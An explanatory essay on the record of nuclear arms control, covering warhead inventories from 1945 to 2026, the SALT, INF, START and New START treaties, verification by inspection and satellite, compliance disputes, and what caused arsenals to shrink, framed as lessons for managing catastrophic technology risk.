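# What the record of nuclear arms control implies about reducing catastrophic technology risk

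## Nuclear weapons, the main agreements and the measure of success

Nuclear arms control is the restraint of nuclear weapons, either by agreement between states or by one state taking a step that a rival then matches. It includes limits on missiles, test bans, inspections and rules of conduct, such as a direct line between two capitals. It need not reduce the number of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began it in earnest in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it has continued with interruptions ever since. No other attempt by rival states to restrain a technology that could kill millions of people in a day has lasted as long, so people who worry about newer technologies, such as artificial intelligence, look to it for guidance.

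### Warheads, delivery vehicles and deterrence

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device itself. Every warhead needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose atoms split in a chain reaction. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 drew their energy from this splitting, or fission, alone. A thermonuclear (hydrogen) weapon uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. Both superpowers had one by 1953. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes thermonuclear weapons as roughly a thousand times more powerful than fission bombs, though that is the upper end of the range. The most numerous American warhead today has a yield of 90 kilotons (90,000 tonnes of TNT), about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

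Fissile material is the hard part of a nuclear weapon to make, and it outlasts the weapon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states hold about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 as a "significant quantity", so the uranium alone is about 40,000 of these. The United States also stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

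A warhead needs a delivery vehicle, which can be a land-based missile, a submarine-launched missile or an aircraft. One missile can carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target, an arrangement called MIRV. The American Trident submarine missile can carry eight warheads and normally carries four or five, so the number of missiles can be a poor guide to the number of warheads.

Strategic weapons are long-range weapons aimed at an adversary's homeland. Tactical (or non-strategic) weapons have shorter ranges and are suited to use on a battlefield or within a region. A tactical weapon can be more powerful than a strategic one. One American strategic warhead yields 8 kilotons, while the tactical bombs that the United States keeps in Europe yield up to 50. Governments also classify weapons differently. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, while the US military classes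 China's medium-range missiles as non-strategic.

States keep these arsenals mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, so states hide missiles in submarines or hold them ready to fire quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on missiles at high alert. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, reported that such missiles could be launched 5 to 15 minutes after an order. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. A force that its owner must use early or lose reduces that stability.

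### The world's arsenals from 1945 to 2026

At the end of 1945 the United States had about half a dozen warheads and no other country had any. The world total was about 370 in 1950, 22,000 in 1960 and more than 36,000 in 1964, according to a series reproduced in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the campaign group CNDP India. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to an official Pentagon figure quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two more decades and passed 40,000.

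The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked in 1986 at about 70,300, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Other estimates are lower. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* gives "over 60,000", probably because its series leaves out retired warheads. By January 2026 the total had fallen 83%, to 12,187. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, and how much of it the treaties caused is disputed. The total is now between its 1958 and 1959 levels, but Kristensen and colleagues warn against reading much into that because today's forces are far more capable.

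Russia has 5,420 of these warheads and the United States 5,042. The rest belong to China (620), France (370), the United Kingdom (225), India (190), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (60).

The total inventory of 12,187 includes every intact warhead, even retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile consists of the 9,745 warheads that armed forces could use. Of these, 4,012 are deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The other 5,733 are in storage and would need some preparation before use.

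The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The military stockpile, meanwhile, has risen by 473 since its low of 9,272 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Between January 2025 and January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's figures, the stockpile rose by 131 and the number of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement fell by 185, so the total fell by 54. There are now 2,442 retired warheads left to dismantle, and dismantlement is slowing. Once new warheads enter service faster than old ones are dismantled, the total will rise too.

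The rise since 2017 is better evidence of a trend than any single year's change. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 added warheads, largely because SIPRI revised its estimate of how many tactical warheads Russia has. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. The 2026 table also includes 80 retired French warheads for which the 2025 table had no figure. Without them, the total would have fallen by 134.

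All of these figures are estimates. Analysts base them on observed forces, official statements and the amount of fissile material a state has probably produced. Estimating is getting harder because Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, France stopped in early 2026, and the last treaty declarations from Washington and Moscow have ended.

### The main agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) and SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) catalogue dozens of agreements on weapons of all kinds. The main nuclear ones are these:

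| Agreement | Signed | Parties | What it covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | 1963 | US, USSR | No weapons; set up a direct link between leaders | In force |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 126 states, not including China or France | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 113 states | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies | In force |
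| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | All but four states | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | In force; made permanent in 1995 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | US, USSR | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired; SALT II was meant to replace it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | US, USSR | Missile defences: 200, later 100, interceptors each | Ended; US withdrew in 2002 |
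| SALT II | 1979 | US, USSR | Long-range missiles and bombers | Never in force; US stopped observing it in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | US, USSR | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Ended; US withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | US, USSR, then its successor states | Deployed strategic warheads and their delivery vehicles | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | US, Russia | Further cuts in strategic warheads | Never in force |
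| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 1996 | Most states | All nuclear explosions | Never in force |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 2002 | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads and their delivery vehicles | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

Four of the thirteen agreements remain in force, and none of them caps the number of weapons that the United States or Russia may own. Every agreement that did so has ended or never took effect. The caps also covered only part of each arsenal. Kristensen and Norris pointed out in 2013 that arms control agreements had traditionally ignored tactical and stored warheads and had not required anyone to destroy a warhead. When the two governments concluded New START, the analyst Tom Collina reported that it allowed each side 1,550 deployed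 strategic warheads by the treaty's own counting rules. The combined limit was therefore 3,100, while the two countries' military stockpiles now total 8,100.

### Expected harm and counterfactual effect

A count of warheads is therefore a poor test of whether arms control works. A better one follows from the classic definition of the practice, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. It names three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less violent if it comes, and to lower the cost of being ready for it. Likelihood and violence combine into a single quantity, expected harm:

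*expected harm = probability of nuclear war × severity*

Probability here means the chance of a nuclear war in a given year, and severity can mean the number of people it would kill. A nuclear war could involve anything from a single weapon to thousands, so the full calculation multiplies the probability of each kind of war by its severity and adds the results.

The value of an agreement is how much it lowers this product, expected harm, compared with a world without the agreement. Both factors matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probability of war is 0.5% and that a war would kill 200 million people. Expected harm is then one million deaths a year. A hotline that lowers the probability to 0.4% prevents 200,000 expected deaths a year, even if it removes no warheads and a war would be just as deadly. A treaty that shrinks arsenals and cuts the death toll to 150 million, but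 makes leaders nervous enough to raise the probability to 0.7%, increases expected harm slightly, to 1.05 million deaths a year.

The benefit must be weighed against the costs, which are money, years of negotiation and political concessions. The benefit is measured in lives and the costs are not, so comparing them requires judgement and does not produce a single net figure. Some costs may be negative, since an agreement can save both sides money they would otherwise have spent on weapons.

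Severity is the easier factor to estimate, though the estimates are still rough. Our World in Data puts the explosive power deliverable in a first strike at more than 15,000 megatons in the early 1980s, enough to destroy over 40% of the world's urban land. Those figures have since fallen to a little over 2,500 megatons and almost 7%. But the damage to agriculture could kill far more people than the explosions, potentially billions, and it may not shrink in proportion to the explosive power.

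Probability is much harder to measure, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The 81 years since then are consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the odds of getting through 81 years without one would be about 44%. At 0.5%, they would be about 67%. An agreement that halved the risk would have been an enormous success, but the absence of war would be only weak evidence of it.

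The number of recorded close calls is an unreliable measure of success. Our World in Data lists more than a dozen, but its list rests largely on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who relied mostly on a 1981 Pentagon summary of accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1980. The list will therefore underrepresent Soviet accidents and later decades. A drop in recorded close calls might only mean that fewer were documented.

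Even where results can be counted, they usually had several causes. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, write that the United States and Russia cut their stockpiles "thanks to a series of bilateral arms control agreements". But the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed in the same years. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, observes that treaties began to require real reductions just as relations between the two countries improved. Without a comparison case, we cannot tell from the timing alone how much each cause contributed.

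The last difficulty is that states tend to sign what they already want. According to Woolf, governments decided they could manage with fewer weapons and then wrote the lower numbers into the later treaties. The Congressional Research Service likewise finds that Cold War agreements "rarely forced" either side to change its planned forces much. SORT is the clearest case. President George W. Bush initially intended to reduce American forces without a treaty, and his administration put the cuts into one only because Russia insisted. Such a treaty may have almost no effect on American numbers, however deep the cuts. It could still reassure the other side or make the cuts harder to reverse, but those claims need their own evidence.

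This bias can also make arms control look less effective than it is. The hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty came soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments. If states also seek agreements when the danger is greatest, a simple comparison of years with and without them would make good agreements look useless or even harmful. Better evidence comes from what each government planned before it signed, what it built afterwards, and what states outside the agreement were doing at the time.

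## Treaty limits on missiles and warheads

Limits on missiles and warheads are the best-known form of nuclear arms control. For each limit, the two governments choose what to count, set a ceiling, tell each other how many they have, inspect, and argue about any discrepancies. The choice of what to count matters most. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers but not the number of their strategic warheads, which increased by more than three-quarters over the next eight years.

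### How a limit works

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, shows the steps in their most developed form. Its negotiators first needed objects that the other side could see. Launchers are easier to count than warheads because satellites can photograph a large concrete missile silo, whereas several warheads can fit under the nose of one missile. But warheads cause the damage, and New START limited both. It counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry.

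According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers (counting bombers) and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The 800-launcher limit prevented either side from keeping hundreds of empty launchers ready to load.

Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared what weapons they had and where, in a database that both updated every six months. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifying tag. When a missile left the factory, its owner had 48 hours to report it. By 2012 the two sides had exchanged over 2,300 such notices, according to a State Department bulletin, the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

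Inspectors checked these declarations by sampling. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could make 18 visits a year, ten of them at short notice to bases with deployed weapons. On each of those ten visits, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, each hidden under a cover. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random picks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty picks over two years would have an 88% chance. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, ten picks would have less than a 10% chance of finding one, so this kind of sampling deters large violations much better than small ones.

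On-site inspections covered only the sites that a country had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the treaties left the search for secret missile bases to satellites and, presumably, spies. Disputes went to a commission of officials from both countries, which met in private and could not impose a ruling. A government that was still dissatisfied could make its complaint public, build more weapons or leave the treaty.

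### SALT and the MIRV loophole

The first limits did not include inspections. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, American satellites could count Soviet silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers.

The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each side's missile defences to its capital and one missile field, according to Bowdoin College's *Tensions Thaw*. Limiting defences can make sense because a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few launched in retaliation. Its rival would also have a reason to build more missiles. The treaty restricted large radars too, because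 interceptors need them for guidance.

The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported the Soviet ceilings as 1,618 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 950 missiles on 62 submarines. The United States could have 1,054 ICBMs and up to 710 submarine missiles. The agreement did not cover bombers and, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, set no limit on warheads. The reference article *SALT Treaties* blames the missing warhead limit on a year's delay in opening the talks. During that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads to several targets, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

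If a treaty freezes launchers but doesn't limit warheads, a country can still add many warheads. For example, a country with 100 launchers, each holding a single-warhead missile, could replace 50 of the missiles with new ones that carry three warheads each. It would still have 100 launchers and comply with the freeze, but it would now have 50 + 150 = 200 warheads. If it later put ten-warhead missiles in the other 50 launchers, it would have 650.

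The American force grew in just this way. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, count 1,054 American ICBM launchers in every year of the 1970s. The warheads on them rose from 1,044 in 1969 to 2,144 in 1975, after three-warhead missiles had gone into 550 of the silos. The change at sea was greater. American submarines had 656 launch tubes in both 1970 and 1978, but their warheads went from 656 to 5,120. The totals, including bombers, were:

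| | End of 1970 | End of 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US launchers and bombers | 2,100 | 2,022 | −4% |
| US strategic warheads | 4,960 | 10,608 | +114% |
| Soviet launchers and bombers | 1,835 | 2,545 | +39% |
| Soviet strategic warheads | 2,216 | 7,480 | +238% |

The Pentagon's public figures were lower, partly because they undercounted the bombs assigned to American bombers. They show the same pattern, with American warheads rising from 4,000 in December 1970 to 9,200 in January 1980 and Soviet warheads rising from 1,800 to 6,000 over the same period.

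SALT I did not cause this growth, since the first American MIRVed missiles went on alert in August 1970, almost two years before the signing. A fairer criticism is that the negotiators had a chance to stop MIRVs and did not take it. It is also unclear how many launchers the freeze prevented. The Soviet Union was already slowing down before it signed, adding 308 ICBMs in 1970 but only 150 in 1971, and the ceiling allowed it 91 more than it then had. Soviet planners may have slowed in expectation of a deal, or they may have been close to the force they wanted.

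SALT II, signed in 1979, set limits on missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties* gives the treaty's ceilings as 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be systems with multiple warheads, including at most 820 ICBMs. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but each side could watch the other's test flights. The negotiators therefore agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as MIRVed. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each type.

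These ceilings were loose. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet build-up, describes MIRVs as "only moderately limited" by SALT II. The treaty never entered into force, though both sides broadly observed it for several years. Between 1980 and 1984, the Soviet Union kept its ICBM launchers at 1,398 but increased the number of warheads on them from 5,002 to 6,420.

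### INF, START I and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced inspections and banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692, though the treaty allowed both countries to keep the warheads.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because, after the deadline, a single banned missile proves a violation. Inspectors verified the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits afterwards. Each side also kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. To tell the two apart, American engineers designed an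 X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's canister and revealed little else.

START I (1991) applied inspections to strategic weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the treaty limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. At most 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and at most 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, a class that only the Soviet Union had.

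START I limited each side to 6,000 "accountable" warheads, calculated by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more than its assigned number. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen bombs, so a country could own well over 6,000 strategic weapons and still comply. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes this as a significant improvement in U.S. knowledge of the Russian arsenal.

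New START required smaller cuts than its warhead ceiling suggests. The ceiling was 74% below START I's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010). But when the two sides first exchanged data in 2011, Russia already had just 1,537 deployed warheads on 521 launchers, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported. The United States had 1,800 on 882. The treaty therefore required the United States to remove 250 warheads and 182 launchers from deployment. Russia did not have to remove any, though it had to cut its total of 865 launchers, deployed or not, to 800. In exchange, the United States got inspections and a cap on future Russian growth. Both sides met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

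### Why inspections are hard to agree on

American and Soviet officials had discussed inspections since the 1950s, yet no Soviet missile base admitted American inspectors until 1988. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. But inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles also learn its layout, which would help anyone planning to attack it.

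A deal therefore has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. Transparency requires monitoring good enough that a side would not gain by cheating. Security requires that monitoring not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal.

These invented numbers show how the requirements can conflict. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring catches a violation in time. A cheater gains 40 if it gets away with it and loses 60 if caught, so cheating is not worthwhile when 60*p* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.4. The deal is worth 30 to the monitoring side, and the secrets it learns through monitoring would be worth 50*p* in a war or an arms race. It will keep the deal as long as 50*p* ≤ 30, or *p* ≤ 0.6. Any *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 meets both conditions.

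Suppose that the sites hold more secrets, worth 100*p*. The safe maximum drops to 0.3, below the 0.4 needed to deter cheating. No level of monitoring works, so the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. A deal becomes possible if satellites alone provide a *p* of 0.4, because neither side then needs to admit inspectors. The two sides can also look for an inspection method that reveals less.

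Coe and Vaynman's actual model is a repeated bargaining game with more variables, but its central result has the same form. The model also implies that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side has a hundred. Their historical cases include the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. SALT I resembles the battleship treaties but relied on satellites instead of spies.

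The INF Treaty fits the argument well. The missiles it covered were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive American plants. The two sides reached agreement after settling for narrower inspections and the factory scanner.

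But the scanner was only part of the change. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet political leaders came to believe their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. This makes the INF case a weaker test than it looks, because leaders who badly want a treaty have a motive to decide that inspections are harmless. The Soviet leaders' desire for a deal may have led to their new view of the risks.

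START, which Coe and Vaynman do not examine, offers a partial check on their theory. Many of its rules look like attempts to allow enough inspection to verify compliance without endangering either side's security. Inspectors could count warheads but not see them uncovered. Baker notes that START I let either side suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, since information that helps inspectors find a missile could also help an enemy hit it. SORT, the 2002 treaty, had no verification of its own. US intelligence agencies doubted that they could verify it once START I expired but expected Russia to comply anyway, because keeping extra weapons was expensive. This also fits the theory, under which states need little monitoring when they have little temptation to cheat.

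Other features of New START had little to do with secrecy. Its negotiators dropped the permanent teams at factory gates, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. They kept the exchange of missile-test data because some senators wanted it, although the chief American negotiator thought it unnecessary. They also simplified inspections because the American military complained about the expense and disruption. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, treat the cost of monitoring as negligible.

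### The compliance record

Baker's review of the ratified US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties finds no case in which either side is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more strategic weapons than a treaty allowed. The violations that did occur were narrower. This record is encouraging, but it also means nobody knows how well the inspections would have worked against a determined attempt.

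The clearest violation was a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a nationwide missile defence. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in 1983. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. Satellites had detected the violation without the help of inspectors, but it took six years and a new Soviet leadership to get that agreement.

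In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at a banned range. Russia denied it and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The United States left the treaty over the issue in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but concedes that the timing of the accusation is ambiguous. American intelligence did this monitoring, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

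Russia breached New START openly. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia suspended its participation the next month.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The delays over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile partly support this. But Washington eventually acted in both cases. It refused to conclude START I until the radar dispute was settled, and it withdrew from the INF Treaty over the missile.

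### Do limits only redirect the competition?

Critics who think that a limit mainly pushes competition into whatever it leaves out usually cite MIRVs. New START also left out Russia's tactical weapons and some of the new "exotic" weapons that President Putin had announced, as the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* points out. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it.

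A government that leads in one technology has good reason to seek limits on others, because those limits can redirect competition toward its strength. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, counts military advantage among the traditional aims of negotiators, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds all three in the American approach to the ABM Treaty.

*Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020) replies that the agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse, though nobody can observe the race that would have happened without them. The better reply is that the critics' main example does not fully support their case. The United States was already deploying MIRVs before SALT I, so the freeze did not create them, though it failed to stop them. Later negotiators learned from this mistake and limited warheads. Trachtenberg's claim is also too strong, because the INF Treaty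 eliminated an entire class of missiles while the two sides were still rivals.

Redirection would do little harm if it led to less useful or less dangerous weapons, but MIRVs on land-based missiles were more dangerous. A missile with ten warheads can threaten several enemy silos if its owner fires first, but its owner loses all ten if the enemy destroys it first. This gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. START I set a special limit on heavy ICBMs to reduce this danger. START II would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

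## What caused the fall in arsenals

Between 1986 and 2026, the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by about 58,000. Treaties account for at most about half of that fall, even on generous assumptions, and probably much less. American, Soviet and Russian presidents withdrew another 17,000 to 25,000 warheads through parallel announcements in 1991 and 1992, and the two governments retired the rest without any agreement. The end of the Cold War made all of these cuts easier, so it has no separate share of the fall.

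### Cuts that no treaty required

The American stockpile shrank for two decades before any treaty required it to. According to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), it fell by a quarter between its 1967 peak and 1986, when it stood at 23,317 warheads. Neither SALT agreement required this reduction, and the Soviet stockpile was still growing, so the United States was not matching Soviet restraint.

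All of the decline over those years was in tactical weapons. According to *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the American environmental group NRDC, the tactical stock fell from 18,484 to 8,772, while the strategic stock rose from 12,409 to 14,481. The United States retired most of its nuclear anti-aircraft missiles as the main Soviet threat shifted from bombers to long-range missiles.

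Better engineering also reduced the number of bombs that planners wanted. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, explain that early bombs had one fixed yield, so the air force stocked many types. Adjustable-yield bombs, introduced in the 1960s, let it cover the same range of targets with fewer. The total explosive power of the American stockpile fell even faster than the number of warheads, from 20,491 megatons in 1960 to 5,415 in 1986.

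Another large cut came under President George W. Bush, whose administration decided in 2004 to shrink the stockpile by almost half. The stockpile fell from 10,457 warheads in 2002 to 5,709 in 2007. SORT did not require this cut, since it allowed the United States to store every warhead it took off a missile.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest informal cuts began on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. The ground-launched weapons consisted of about 2,100 artillery shells and short-range missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy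 Forever* (2016).

The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, to move naval tactical weapons into central storage, and to separate air-defence warheads from their missiles and destroy some of them. Boris Yeltsin repeated these pledges for Russia in January 1992 and promised a deeper cut in air-launched weapons. Together the announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

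Much of the appeal of the presidential initiatives was their speed. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that both governments feared losing control of tactical weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. An armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. Bush also ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and the air force finished the next day. Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a verifiable treaty for tactical weapons, but the US government was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

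The initiatives therefore had no inspections. Neither side declared how many tactical weapons it had at the start, so a promise to cut some percentage of them was hard to check. The two governments also disagreed about what counted as "central storage". The Americans meant depots far from the ships and missiles, while the Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, including some on naval bases. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through a NATO–Russia forum, but this stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999.

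Whether Russia finished its cuts is uncertain. In 2004 its diplomats said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and was almost done, but six months later Moscow declared it no longer considered itself bound by its pledges. The general in charge of warhead storage said in 2007 that Russia had eliminated its warheads for ground-launched weapons, and Sokov and Potter think it probably fulfilled its pledges around then. But Sutyagin (2012), in *Atomic Accounting*, estimated from the structure of Russian military units that the ground forces still had 128 to 210 assigned warheads in 2012, which is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's promise.

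Published estimates of how many weapons the initiatives removed also differ widely. Sokov and Potter credit them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* gives perhaps 17,000. Most of the gap probably comes from differing estimates of the initial Soviet stockpile. One estimate is that Soviet tactical warheads fell by 17,000, from almost 22,000 in 1991 to about 5,000 in the early 2000s. Sutyagin estimates a fall of 9,700, from 13,000 to 3,300 by 2005. Adding an American reduction of about 7,300 brings the totals to roughly 24,000 and 17,000. Russia's claim of a 75% cut doesn't show which estimate is right, because it is consistent with both.

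### Removing the Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its strategic weapons were in four countries. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads and Kazakhstan about 1,400, which nominally made them the world's third and fourth largest nuclear powers. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and by May 1992 Russian troops had moved the tactical warheads to Russia.

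That month the new states of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to join START I and to enter the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine hesitated longest. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, and in December Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

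Treaties had a clearer effect on the removal of Soviet warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan than on most of the decline in arsenals. Russia refused to bring START I into force until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington and Moscow both had a reason to press Kyiv to join. The transfers prevented three additional nuclear states, but they did not lower the world total by themselves, since the warheads only moved to Russia.

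The United States paid for much of the work through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it in 1991. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 ICBMs, 500 silos, 155 bombers and more than 30 missile submarines. Deactivating a warhead means taking it off its missile or bomber. Russian workers took the warheads apart later, in closed plants.

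These totals overlap with the effect of the treaties, because START I required Russia to eliminate many of the same missiles and silos. Russia might have retired much of this ageing equipment anyway, though more slowly. Nunn-Lugar probably made the most difference in the other three republics, which had little money for the work. Kazakhstan alone had 104 silos for the SS-18, a missile that could carry ten warheads.

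Under a separate agreement, the 1993 Megatons to Megawatts deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, while most power reactors use less than 5%, so each tonne became about 29 tonnes of fuel. At 25 kilograms per weapon, 500 tonnes is enough for 20,000 warheads. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the programme, and shipments ended in 2013.

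Russia had already chosen which warheads to scrap, so the deal did not cause their retirement. It gave Russia an income from scrapping them and put the uranium beyond military use. It survived the Kosovo war and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, probably because both sides were making money from it.

### The decline by warhead class and decade

The table roughly breaks down the American and Russian stockpiles, excluding retired warheads as far as the sources allow. The Soviet "tactical and other" figure for 1986 is the Carnegie Endowment's total of 40,700 minus Norris and Cochran's count of strategic warheads.

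| | 1986 | 2026 | Fall | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strategic | 14,500 | 3,500 | 11,000 | 20% |
| US tactical | 8,800 | 200 | 8,600 | 15% |
| Soviet/Russian strategic | 10,200 | 2,600 | 7,600 | 14% |
| Soviet/Russian tactical and other | 30,500 | 1,800 | 28,700 | 51% |
| Total | 64,000 | 8,100 | 55,900 | 100% |

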